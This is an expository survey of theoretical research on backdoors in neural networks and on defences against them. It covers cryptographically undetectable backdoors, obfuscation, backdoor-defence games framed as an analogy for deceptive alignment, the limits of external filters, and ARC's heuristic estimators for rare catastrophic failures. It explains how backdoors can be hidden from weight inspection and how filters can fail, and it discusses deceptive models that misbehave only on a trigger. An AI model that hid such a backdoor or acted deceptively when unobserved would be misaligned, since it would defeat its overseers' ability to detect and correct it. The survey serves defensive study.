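Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. That conclusion is too broad for certifiers that can read the weights, because the white-box theorems cover only two training methods. The argument also requires that honest training produce robust classifiers, and there is reason to doubt this for random Fourier features.

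Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise this doubt in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing how well its owner can do using the key with the best an efficient outsider can do without it. A strength above 1 means the key gives its owner an advantage. They report that the 2022 construction based on continuous learning with errors has a strength below 1, because outsiders can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation.

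The 2022 theorem remains true because it concerns only detection. Anyone can check an adversarial example once someone has found it. If outsiders can find adversarial examples in backdoored networks, the same method must also work on honestly trained ones. Otherwise it would detect the backdoor, which the theorem rules out. The honest networks were therefore not robust either, so this construction gives no example of a robust network that a certifier cannot tell from a fragile one.

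Even where the argument applies, it does not rule out certifying networks trained in other ways. It also does not rule out defences that don't require knowing whether a classifier has a backdoor, such as averaging its outputs over noisy copies of each input.

### Hiding from unlimited computing power

The backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues construct stays hidden even from a tester with unlimited computing power. Their main theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

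- The first layer has random Gaussian weights that training does not change, and it compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m.
- The later layers roughly preserve distances, so they cannot greatly enlarge or shrink the difference between two inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The second condition excludes many ordinary classifiers, because reducing an image to ten scores discards most of the differences between images. It suits networks that produce embeddings, which represent similar images with similar lists of numbers.

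This backdoor is a secret list of 1s and −1s that the trainer can add to any input with almost no effect on the output. The original and altered inputs form what Bogdanov and colleagues call a collision. Suppose the first layer has a single unit with weights 1.31, 0.5, −0.6 and 1.2. Adding 1, 1, 1 and −1 to the four inputs changes the unit's total by 1.31 + 0.5 − 0.6 − 1.2 = 0.01. Anyone can find these signs by trying all 16 combinations, but an image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴.

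Honest networks have such lists too, because there are so many combinations of signs that some nearly cancel out in every unit. An honest trainer doesn't know what these lists are. The dishonest trainer chooses a list first and then draws random weights that fit it. This favours sets of weights that fit many lists. But Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of lists varies little from one random set of weights to another, so the dishonest trainer's weights have almost the same distribution as honest ones.

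The difference, measured by total variation distance, is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest advantage that any test can have, however long it runs. The theorem needs a hardness assumption only to show that outsiders cannot find collisions of their own, whereas the 2022 white-box theorems need one to keep the backdoor hidden. If worst-case lattice problems turned out to be easy, the tampering would still be undetectable, but the trainer might no longer have an advantage over anyone else. If they are hard, the trainer's advantage can be enormous, because the backdoor's strength grows roughly like 2^(n/m).

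The statistical guarantee is weaker in another respect, because √(m/n) is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that nearly reaches this limit. It adds up the squares of all the first layer's weights, and the sum tends to be slightly smaller for a backdoored network. With 10,000 inputs and 100 units, the sum averages 1,000,000 for an honest network and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, so the test's advantage is only about 0.03. But a buyer with 2,000 networks from one trainer, either all honest or each with its own backdoor, could combine the sums and correctly tell which case holds about 94 per cent of the time. If the advantage were negligible, no collection of practical size would help.

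Statistical closeness also limits what the backdoor can do to a network. If every backdoored network has collisions, almost every honestly trained one must have them too, since otherwise checking for collisions would tell the two apart. The backdoor therefore gives the trainer secret knowledge of a weakness that the network would almost certainly have had anyway. A certifier that rejected every network of this kind would nearly always be right, although Bogdanov and colleagues present their result as an obstacle to certifying robustness.

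It is also unclear how much harm a collision would do. Changing every pixel by one brightness level should hardly affect a good network's output, and the researchers enlarged the change in their demonstration with pictures of clothing. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that collisions could help an attacker cause false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems. They also propose a benign use, in which a trainer reveals the secret list to prove that it trained the network. Anyone could check the claim by comparing the network's outputs for the list and for a list of zeros.

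In one of their experiments, with 100 inputs and 10 units, the secret list changed the first layer's output by only 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best list found by three other algorithms changed it by 0.03. This suggests that knowing the secret list gives a large advantage in practice, but the researchers acknowledge that the statistical guarantee no longer holds when the planted value is this small. They think efficient tests might still fail to detect the backdoor, but leave the question open.

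### The need for a malicious trainer

All these theorems concern a trainer who deliberately plants a backdoor and keeps the key. They do not show that ordinary training creates one. The white-box results require a random first layer that stays fixed, whereas developers usually train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues did not determine whether their white-box backdoors would survive further training. Researchers have since worked on hiding backdoors in more practical networks, and their support for undetectability ranges from proofs under computational assumptions to experimental evidence alone.

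The attacker also needs to do more than add bad examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training installs a secret rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor, the training procedure has learned that rule from the labels, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. This argument doesn't apply to the 2022 backdoors, because there the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training.

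Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together as they used more examples. When learning the secret required solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, both stayed at chance. However, the theorem assumes that the defender has a representative sample of inputs, labeled by whether they trigger the backdoor. A defender who has never seen the backdoor in use may have no way to get such a sample.

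## Program obfuscation and the limits of inspecting a network

The 2022 white-box theorems cover only two training methods, so a tester who reads the weights of a network trained another way might still find a backdoor. Cryptographers had already asked, more generally, how much anyone can learn by reading a program that they could not learn by running it.

### Programs that reveal only their behaviour

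*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) describes an obfuscator as a compiler that turns a program into an "unintelligible" one that behaves the same way. In the strongest sense of "unintelligible", the new program is a virtual black box, meaning that someone with its code can efficiently compute only what they could also compute by running it on inputs of their choice. A company could then publish a program that contains a password, and nobody could extract the password from the code.

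Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof uses two programs that share two long random strings, a and b. The first, the lock, outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. The second, the tester, takes a program as input, runs it on a for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise. If the lock is replaced with a dummy that always outputs 0, someone who can only run the programs would have to guess a to notice, which is hopeless if a has 100 digits. But someone who has the code of both programs, however well an obfuscator has scrambled it, can run the tester on the other program's code and get 1 for the lock or 0 for the dummy.

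The lock and the tester can be combined into one program, with an extra input that selects which half to run, and no obfuscator can turn that program into a virtual black box. (For circuits, whose inputs have fixed length, the proof needs a further step that uses encryption.) The combined program is artificial, and the theorem does not show that ordinary programs leak in the same way. But Barak and colleagues also built encryption and signature schemes that nobody can obfuscate, and extended the result to shallow circuits of threshold gates, which closely resemble small neural networks.

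### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is a weaker goal. It requires that if two programs have the same size and behaviour, their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable. For example, suppose one program computes (x + 1)² and another of the same size computes x² + 2x + 1. After one of them is obfuscated, no efficient test can determine which it was.

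Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed that iO hides whatever any obfuscator can, although its guarantee may seem too weak to hide anything useful. Suppose another obfuscator turns a program P into a program Q that hides a secret. If we pad P to the length of Q and apply iO to both, nobody can tell the results apart. The obfuscated Q cannot reveal the secret, because anyone who holds Q could apply iO to it themselves. The obfuscated P therefore does not reveal the secret either.

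One way to achieve iO is to output the first circuit, in some fixed order, that behaves like the original. This removes every trace of how the original worked, but finding that circuit seems to take exponential time. If P equalled NP, finding it would be easy, so iO would exist even though one-way functions and almost all cryptography would not. Theorems that use iO to hide something therefore usually also assume that one-way functions exist.

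Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, constructed an efficient version from four hardness assumptions:

- **SXDH.** In each of two groups linked by a bilinear map, nobody who sees gᵃ and gᵇ can tell gᵃᵇ from a random element.
- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Nobody can tell linear equations modulo p with a small error in each from random ones.
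- **Learning parity with noise (LPN), modulo p.** The same holds when most of the equations are exact and a few have arbitrary errors.
- **A very simple pseudorandom generator.** Some function stretches n random bits to n^(1+τ) random-looking ones, for a constant τ above 0, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.

All four assumptions must hold against attackers with subexponential running time, which is far longer than polynomial, so even an attack too slow to be practical could undermine the proof. SXDH looks the most exposed. It needs groups that cryptographers build from elliptic curves, and anyone who could compute discrete logarithms in those groups could break it. A quantum computer could do this. The claimed AI-found attack on elliptic-curve discrete logarithms might also weaken SXDH, if it is correct and applies to these curves.

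Known constructions are also far too inefficient to use. In 2017, obfuscating a program that only checks whether 32 input bits are all 1 took 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes of code.

### The worst case of an unreadable network

People who study a network's weights hope to learn things that testing would not show, such as which algorithm it uses. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) show in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* how to convert a network into a Boolean circuit and back, so if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists for circuits, it exists for neural networks too. If so, some networks would be obfuscated programs, and a tool meant to identify the algorithm inside any network would fail on them, because nobody can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two networks with the same size and behaviour. Theorists therefore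 treat obfuscated programs as the worst case for interpreting networks.

The definition of iO does not directly cover a backdoored network and a clean one, because they do not behave identically. But one-way functions can make the inputs on which they differ practically impossible to find, and a careful construction can then use iO to hide the difference in the code as well. Kalavasis and colleagues use this to extend the 2022 black-box result to white-box access. They consider a company that trains a network by any method and obfuscates it before release. If iO and one-way functions exist, a dishonest company can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to every weight, and that onlookers cannot copy. With a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text, they extend the attack to language models.

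The 2022 paper left open whether a natural training method could have a backdoor with both properties. This result answers that question only if obfuscating every network counts as natural. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a company might obfuscate its networks to protect trade secrets or private training data. Bogdanov and colleagues reply that the honest models in this setting are contrived, since they too must contain obfuscated circuits. A bank could also refuse to buy an obfuscated network. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and leave open whether weaker cryptography would be enough.

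### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, give the defender an easier task. The defender does not have to say whether a function has a backdoor, only whether a particular input triggers one. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
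2. Chance picks an input x* from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*, each half the time. It can read the function's full description, and must say which pair it has.

Suppose the class consists of rules that approve every loan applicant whose credit score reaches some cutoff, and ε is 0.1 per cent. To change the answer for x*, the attacker has to move the cutoff past that applicant, but at most 0.1 per cent of applicants may lie between the old cutoff and the new one. This is impossible for most triggers. The defender can flag any applicant among the 0.1 per cent just above the cutoff or the 0.1 per cent just below it. This catches every valid backdoor and wrongly flags about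 0.2 per cent of ordinary applicants.

The defender's success depends on the attacker choosing f before seeing the random trigger x*. Suppose each rule approves exactly one application out of a vast number. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, it could put a backdoor in f by making it approve only x*, then remove the backdoor by making f* approve only some other random application. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a rule that approves one random application and a different random application that the rule rejects, so it could only guess.

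### Why learnable classes can be defended

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of outputs. Credit cutoffs have VC dimension 1, because no cutoff approves the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension d, the best defender's probability of losing grows in proportion to dε until the defender can do no better than guess.

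To see why the defender can't do better, suppose every combination of outputs is possible on some d inputs, and f's outputs on them are chosen at random. If ε is at least 1/d, the attacker can flip the output on the trigger, since this changes only one input in d. The resulting outputs are still random, so the defender learns nothing from them.

When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can predict the function's original output on the suspect input from its outputs on other inputs. Suppose d is 10 and ε is one in 100,000. The defender runs the function on 20,000 random inputs. With a probability of at least 80 per cent, the attacker changed the output on none of them. A method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth then predicts the original output on a random input with an error rate of at most about one in 2,000. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote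 of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the function's output on the suspect input, the defender reports a trigger. With enough repetitions, the defender loses less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

That prediction method takes exponential time. But some classes are efficiently PAC learnable, meaning a fast algorithm can find a nearly correct function from random examples. The defender can use that algorithm instead, so these classes all have an efficient defence. When all parties share a random oracle, some classes have an efficient defence but are not efficiently PAC learnable. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that such classes also exist without the oracle if one-way functions exist.

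### Why general circuits cannot be defended

This defence fails for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The class includes pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, so no efficient learner can predict them. Christiano and colleagues prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even though it can read the circuit and search for the key or the place where the attacker changed an output.

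In their proof, f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which can be changed into f* in two stages. We first rewrite the program to store its output on x* separately, and replace its key with one that works on every other input but reveals nothing about that output. This doesn't change the program's behaviour, so iO hides the rewrite. We then flip the stored output. The correct output on x* looks like a random bit to anyone who has only the reduced key, so the flipped output looks just as random.

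A defender with unlimited time would win this game easily, so the obstacle is entirely computational. Circuits that take a million bits to describe have VC dimension at most a million, and with 100-bit inputs the attacker changes only one output in 2¹⁰⁰.

### Defences that look at the mechanism

Christiano and colleagues also found a case where reading the function works better than learning it. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the inputs are uniformly random, and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. A random input reaches a leaf 20 or more checks deep less than 0.1 per cent of the time. If f and f* differ on the trigger, they differ on every input that reaches the same two leaves, so the depths of those leaves must add up to at least 40. The trigger's leaf in f is rarely 20 or more checks deep, so its leaf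 in f* almost always is. The defender only has to run the tree once on the input and check the depth of the leaf it reaches.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic. A natural way to extend it to logical formulas would be to check whether any gate receives a combination of inputs that is rare for random data. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. Its output is wrong on only one input, but every gate receives every combination for at least an eighth of random data. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare event, so a defence might have to simplify a formula before inspecting it.

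The paper studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate only when it sees cues that it is in training. Here f is a cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger is an input that is rare in training. Christiano and colleagues note that the analogy is flawed because the trigger in deceptive alignment arises from the training data and the model's design, rather than being drawn at random. They also distrust the learning-based defence in this setting, because a similar learning process produced the deception. A defence that recognised how a model detects that it is in training should carry over better, but they have almost no examples of such a defence beyond the one for decision trees.

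### Removing a backdoor without finding it

These theorems do not rule out removing a backdoor that nobody can detect. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their method extends the self-correction of programs to trained models. It queries the model at random points, so the backdoor's owner cannot choose where the queries fall.

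The goal, called canonicalization, is for the procedure to produce essentially the same result from a model, backdoored or not, as it would from a clean model generated independently. This requires an assumption about the task but none about the model's inner workings. For tasks in which the correct labels are close to a linear function or a polynomial, the procedure can remove a backdoor's effect from the answer to one input at a time. For yes-or-no tasks dominated by a few parities (whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd), it can build a whole clean model. Changing 0.1 per cent of a model's outputs shifts its correlation with any parity by at most 0.002, so a rarely used backdoor can neither hide an important parity nor make an unimportant one look important.

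A common defence against adversarial examples is to average a model's outputs over noisy copies of an input. This is less reliable here because an attacker who targets one input can corrupt the outputs for everything near it without noticeably reducing the model's accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues' method instead uses queries distributed like ordinary inputs, on which an accurate model is mostly right.

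The two approaches to defence make nearly opposite assumptions:

| | Backdoor-defence game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the task | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the suspect input | Chance | The attacker |
| Defender's access to the model | Full description | Queries only |
| Errors in the correct labels | None | Allowed |
| Goal | Recognise a trigger | Give an accurate answer that a backdoor cannot influence |

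Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removing a backdoor requires some assumption about the task, and that in some cases it is as hard as training a new model. Their method does not contradict the theorem about circuits, because it needs a kind of structure that a pseudorandom function lacks. As far as anyone knows, the task of judging a contract lacks that structure too.

### Computing after the question arrives

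Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study a defender who trains the model honestly but faces inputs designed to cause mistakes. They call an attack transferable if it fools every defender below a certain size and none of them can tell its inputs from ordinary ones. For classification tasks that are easy enough to learn, they prove that at least one side can win if it has about the square of the other's resources. For example, ignoring constants, either an attacker with a trillion operations can fool every defender limited to a million, or a defender with a trillion operations can publish a model that withstands every attacker limited to a million.

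The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game between small attackers and small defenders. If the defenders have the advantage, the published defence raises an alarm whenever a good mixture of those defenders disagrees with the model's answer. This works because a classification question has only one right answer, unlike a request to summarise a document, which can have several good ones.

For tasks with many valid answers, Gluch and colleagues construct a case in which no published model is safe, but a defender that can compute after seeing the input is safe. The task is to carry further a long calculation whose steps cannot be skipped. An attacker can feed a fixed model its own answers until the calculation reaches a point that the model cannot get past. Encryption hides how far the calculation has gone, so the model cannot distinguish difficult questions from easy ones. The defender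 carries out the extra steps, which takes about the square root of its training budget, without having to detect whether the input is an attack.

This supports the experimental finding that reasoning models became harder to fool when they had more time to think. The support is limited because the active defender in the proof does a separate calculation instead of reasoning with the published model. The result also relies on several advanced cryptographic tools.

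### Filters outside the model

A company that can neither inspect nor repair a model may try to guard it with a filter, a separate program that blocks harmful requests or replies. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models no efficient filter of requests works. They assume that the filter must let ordinary requests through and is much faster than the model. They argue that a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and the company would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

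The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can create quickly but nobody can read without a long calculation. If such puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish some harmful requests from innocent ones. The theorem does not rule out a filter that uses as much computing time as the model. Two further theorems cover every polynomial-time filter, but only if the model cooperates with malicious users through a secret or public key.

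Ball and colleagues prove a limit on filters that check replies, which applies even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But their proof constructs the standard of harm along with the model, and neither the model nor the filter can consult this standard directly. The proof shows that some harm could be undetectable in a reply, but not that filters must miss recognisable dangers such as instructions for a bomb.

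Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their models are contrived, but point to a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed purely theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. They conclude that no filter outside a model can make it safe, and that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. Their theorems show only that some models defeat such filters, so the conclusion is too broad if it is meant to cover all models. It is still a fair warning against relying on a filter when a model comes from an untrusted source.

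Access to the weights of such a model would not necessarily help, since the model could be obfuscated. A developer who trained the model has more information than the weights alone. Christiano and colleagues note that in their circuit construction, a defender who had the original key could easily find the trigger, and they suggest studying games in which the defender also sees how the function was made. For a neural network, the defender would see the training data and the record of the training process.

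## Heuristic estimators and the presumption of independence

A company that trains a model can record how the weights developed, but it still needs a way to predict the model's behavior from that record. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, wants to make such predictions using formal arguments that are weaker than proofs and open to revision.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Research update* compares this aim with three alternatives. Testing shows how a model behaves on one kind of input, but the model may behave differently on another. Interpretability research, which studies a network's inner workings, mostly depends on people understanding what they find. Formal proof doesn't depend on human understanding, but ARC thinks that tight proofs about interesting behaviour in large networks are out of reach. People wouldn't have to understand ARC's arguments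 either, because a program would read them, so an argument might be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself.

### A guess that arguments can revise

In a random 3SAT formula with 20 variables and 60 clauses, each clause fails for one of the eight settings of its three variables, so a random setting satisfies it with probability 7/8. If we treat the clauses as independent, we expect 2²⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰ ≈ 348 settings to satisfy all of them. This product is the exact average over random formulas, but it is only a guess for a particular formula, because clauses that share variables are not independent.

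Suppose we notice that a variable x occurs in nine clauses and is never negated. Setting x to true satisfies all nine, which leaves 51 clauses and an estimate of 578 solutions. If x is false, each of the nine clauses has only two variables left to satisfy it, and the estimate is 43. Adding the two cases raises the total estimate from 348 to 621. If x had instead been negated in four of the nine clauses, the same calculation would have lowered the estimate from 348 to 320.

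The first estimate used the presumption of independence, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). If we know the averages of two quantities but nothing about how they are related, we estimate the average of their product by multiplying the two averages. We revise the estimate if we later find a connection.

Mathematicians often reason this way about primes. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Together, this and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers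 is even. A heuristic argument can therefore give us high confidence in a conclusion that is completely wrong.

Christiano and colleagues looked at a random sample of the 105 Wikipedia pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a heuristic argument they considered convincing for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because without a formal definition they could not measure how often equally convincing arguments support false conclusions.

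### What a heuristic estimator must do

A heuristic estimator would be an efficient program that receives a mathematical expression and any number of arguments about it. Unlike a proof verifier, it would always return a best guess at the expression's value, even without a valid proof. It would not look for arguments itself. Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
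- Estimates are linear, so the estimate of X + Y is the estimate of X plus the estimate of Y, and doubling X doubles its estimate.
- The estimator respects proofs. If someone can prove that X is at least 0, some argument keeps its estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
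- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

For example, if eight of the 60 clauses contain the same three variables, one for each possible pattern of "not", no setting of the variables satisfies all eight. Once an estimator has a proof of this, its estimate of the number of solutions must be 0, however many arguments support an estimate in the hundreds.

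These properties can fail for a simple estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and always outputs the midpoint. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator then assigns 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). The products always add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2, so the estimator isn't linear. It also breaks the presumption of independence, which would give each product 1/4.

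Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and did not claim that having all six would make an estimator reasonable. Someone could also bias an estimate by choosing which arguments to present. Two clauses that share one variable, with the same sign in both, are both true with probability 25/32, slightly more than the 49/64 that independence gives. If the signs differ, the probability is 24/32, slightly less. Someone who mentions only the pairs with matching signs can keep raising the estimate without making a false statement.

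The six properties do not rule this out. Christiano and colleagues also do not require that every valid argument improve the estimate, because they expect some valid arguments to make it worse. Their main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts the informal arguments mathematicians consider sound without accepting spurious ones.

### Cumulants on a small circuit

Some methods handle particular kinds of correlation. Let x, y and z be fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. One gate computes a = x AND y, another computes b = y AND z, and a third outputs a AND b. Each of a and b is 1 a quarter of the time, so the presumption of independence gives an average output of 1/16. The true average is 1/8, because the output is 1 exactly when all three tosses are 1.

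The estimate is too low because a and b both depend on y. Their covariance, which measures how much they vary together, is the mean of x times the mean of z times the variance of y, or 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16. Adding this to the first estimate gives the correct 1/8.

Means and covariances are the first- and second-order cumulants. A third-order cumulant measures a relationship among three quantities that can't be detected from any two of them. Suppose x, y and z are each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a circuit computes a = xy, b = yz and c = xz, then outputs the product abc. The output is always 1, because it equals x²y²z². But a, b and c each average 0 and no two of them are correlated, so a method that tracks only means and covariances estimates the output as 0. The third-order cumulant of a, b and c is 1, and including it corrects the estimate to 1.

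Cumulant propagation, which the 2022 paper introduced, starts with the cumulants of the inputs and computes those of each layer from those of the layer before. It ignores cumulants above a chosen order, which amounts to presuming that larger groups of variables have no relationship of their own. This limits the computation, because the number of cumulants grows rapidly with order. A layer of 256 units has about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order ones and 4 billion fourth-order ones, counting every ordering.

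### Errors the estimator cannot foresee

ARC later looked for a more general test of whether an estimator is reasonable. Suppose we want the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Before we calculate any of them, a sensible guess is 4.5 for each digit, or 90 in total. The digit for 101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The digit for 102 is 4, which brings it back to 90.

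An estimator that expected the second digit to lower its estimate should have lowered it already. ARC calls this the principle of unpredictable errors. One formal version, iterated estimation, says that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where G is the estimator, Y is the quantity, Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is part of that set. In the example, an estimator that knows only the first digit should estimate that its guess after seeing the second will be 90.5, the same as its present guess. A stronger version, error orthogonality, also requires that the estimator's errors be uncorrelated with its other estimates.

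Both versions require the estimator to estimate its own output, and this nesting causes serious difficulties, ARC found. ARC therefore tried an objective version called accuracy, which replaces the outer estimate with a real average over expressions drawn from a stated distribution. The estimator's errors must average 0 over that distribution, given the arguments it has.

ARC tested this by trying to estimate the average product of several correlated Gaussian variables and the permanent of a matrix, a quantity that also appeared in the early work on interactive proofs. In both cases ARC ran into obstacles even with a few simple arguments. It rejected accuracy as the right definition and left open how to formalise the principle.

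### Rare failures and unusual reasons

ARC wants to use heuristic estimators to estimate how often a model will do something disastrous. Testing works badly for failures that occur once in a billion inputs, and such failures can become common when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

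Suppose a program labels an output catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If an explanation of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* notes that estimating this probability by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million in total. A developer could then train the model to reduce the estimated probability without having seen a catastrophe. The estimate depends on the conditions being independent, which they would not be if the model deliberately met all three at once.

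The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes an early experiment on a simpler rare event, a small transformer choosing a particular unlikely word or word fragment as its next output. The paper compares importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling oversamples inputs that are likely to cause the rare output, then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the network's internal values and extends it to estimate the rare output's probability.

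A second use is mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags good results that a model achieves for an unusual reason. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. The cameras can show a diamond because it is still there or because someone has tampered with the cameras. ARC would find arguments that explain why the model does well in training, where the diamond really stays in the vault. If the model later does well on a new input but those arguments imply that it should do badly, the system raises an alarm.

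It is hard to define what counts as an unusual reason. If a model stops a thief with a new kind of lock, it keeps the diamond safe in a way that training did not include, so the system might flag this too. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and work on it was mostly on hold by 2026.

### Matching and beating sampling

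In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. *Competing with sampling* uses the name "matching sampling principle" for the claim that this is possible. Under this principle, a network of any design should have an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of its list of weights. Given this explanation, an estimator should be able to match the accuracy of any number of samples in about the time it takes to run them.

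To prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the estimator to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network, and compares its average error with that of sampling. In a more practical version, another program monitors the training and builds the explanation, using about as much compute as the training itself. ARC considers this doubling of compute a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

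The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word ARC has not defined exactly. The main idea is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. In ARC's example from number theory, each number up to 2³⁰ scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If 60 of 100 randomly chosen numbers score 1, sampling gives an estimate of 0.2. A mechanistic estimator starts at 0 because there is no reason to favour either score. It then adjusts only for the numbers it has checked, so its estimate becomes 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. The true average is very close to 0.

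By the same rule, the estimator would learn almost nothing about a network's other answers from 100 harmless ones. A deceptive model would also pass those tests, which is a reason to accept the rule here even though it seems perverse for an ordinary program. An estimator that follows the rule needs an argument about how the network works before it can predict harmless answers on other inputs.

By the end of 2025, ARC had reported mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on several random problems, including estimating the fraction of variable assignments that satisfy a random 3SAT formula. The most developed result concerns multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function such as ReLU. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents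 a method that takes the weights of a particular random network and uses cumulant propagation to estimate that network's average output over Gaussian inputs.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, their best method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. The experiments used ReLU networks with up to 256 units per layer, and the researchers treated the average of about 17 billion samples as the true answer.

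| Task | Result at a similar computing cost |
|---|---|
| Average output, 2 hidden layers of width 256 | About 1,000 times better than sampling |
| Average output, 4 hidden layers of width 256 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| Average output, 8 hidden layers of width 256 | Worse than sampling when the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |
| Training a network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16 | Slightly less efficient than ordinary training |

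The first three rows compare mean squared errors. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only about 1 to 10. The success also depended on correcting for cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once. Without these corrections, the error did not shrink as the networks became wider.

The result most relevant to safety concerns rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last hidden layer so that each unit output 1 if its input exceeded 3, and 0 otherwise. With enough compute for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing 0 for events rarer than one in 5,695. With similar compute, the cumulant method had an error below 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer (about two in a million). It beat the other methods until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

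These comparisons count arithmetic operations and leave out repeated work that an optimised program could avoid. In practice, minor operations took up most of the running time. A more important limitation is that random networks contain no deceptive strategy or other learned structure to explain. In a trained network, the largest cumulants may be of high order, and ignoring them could ruin the estimate. ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the final weights.

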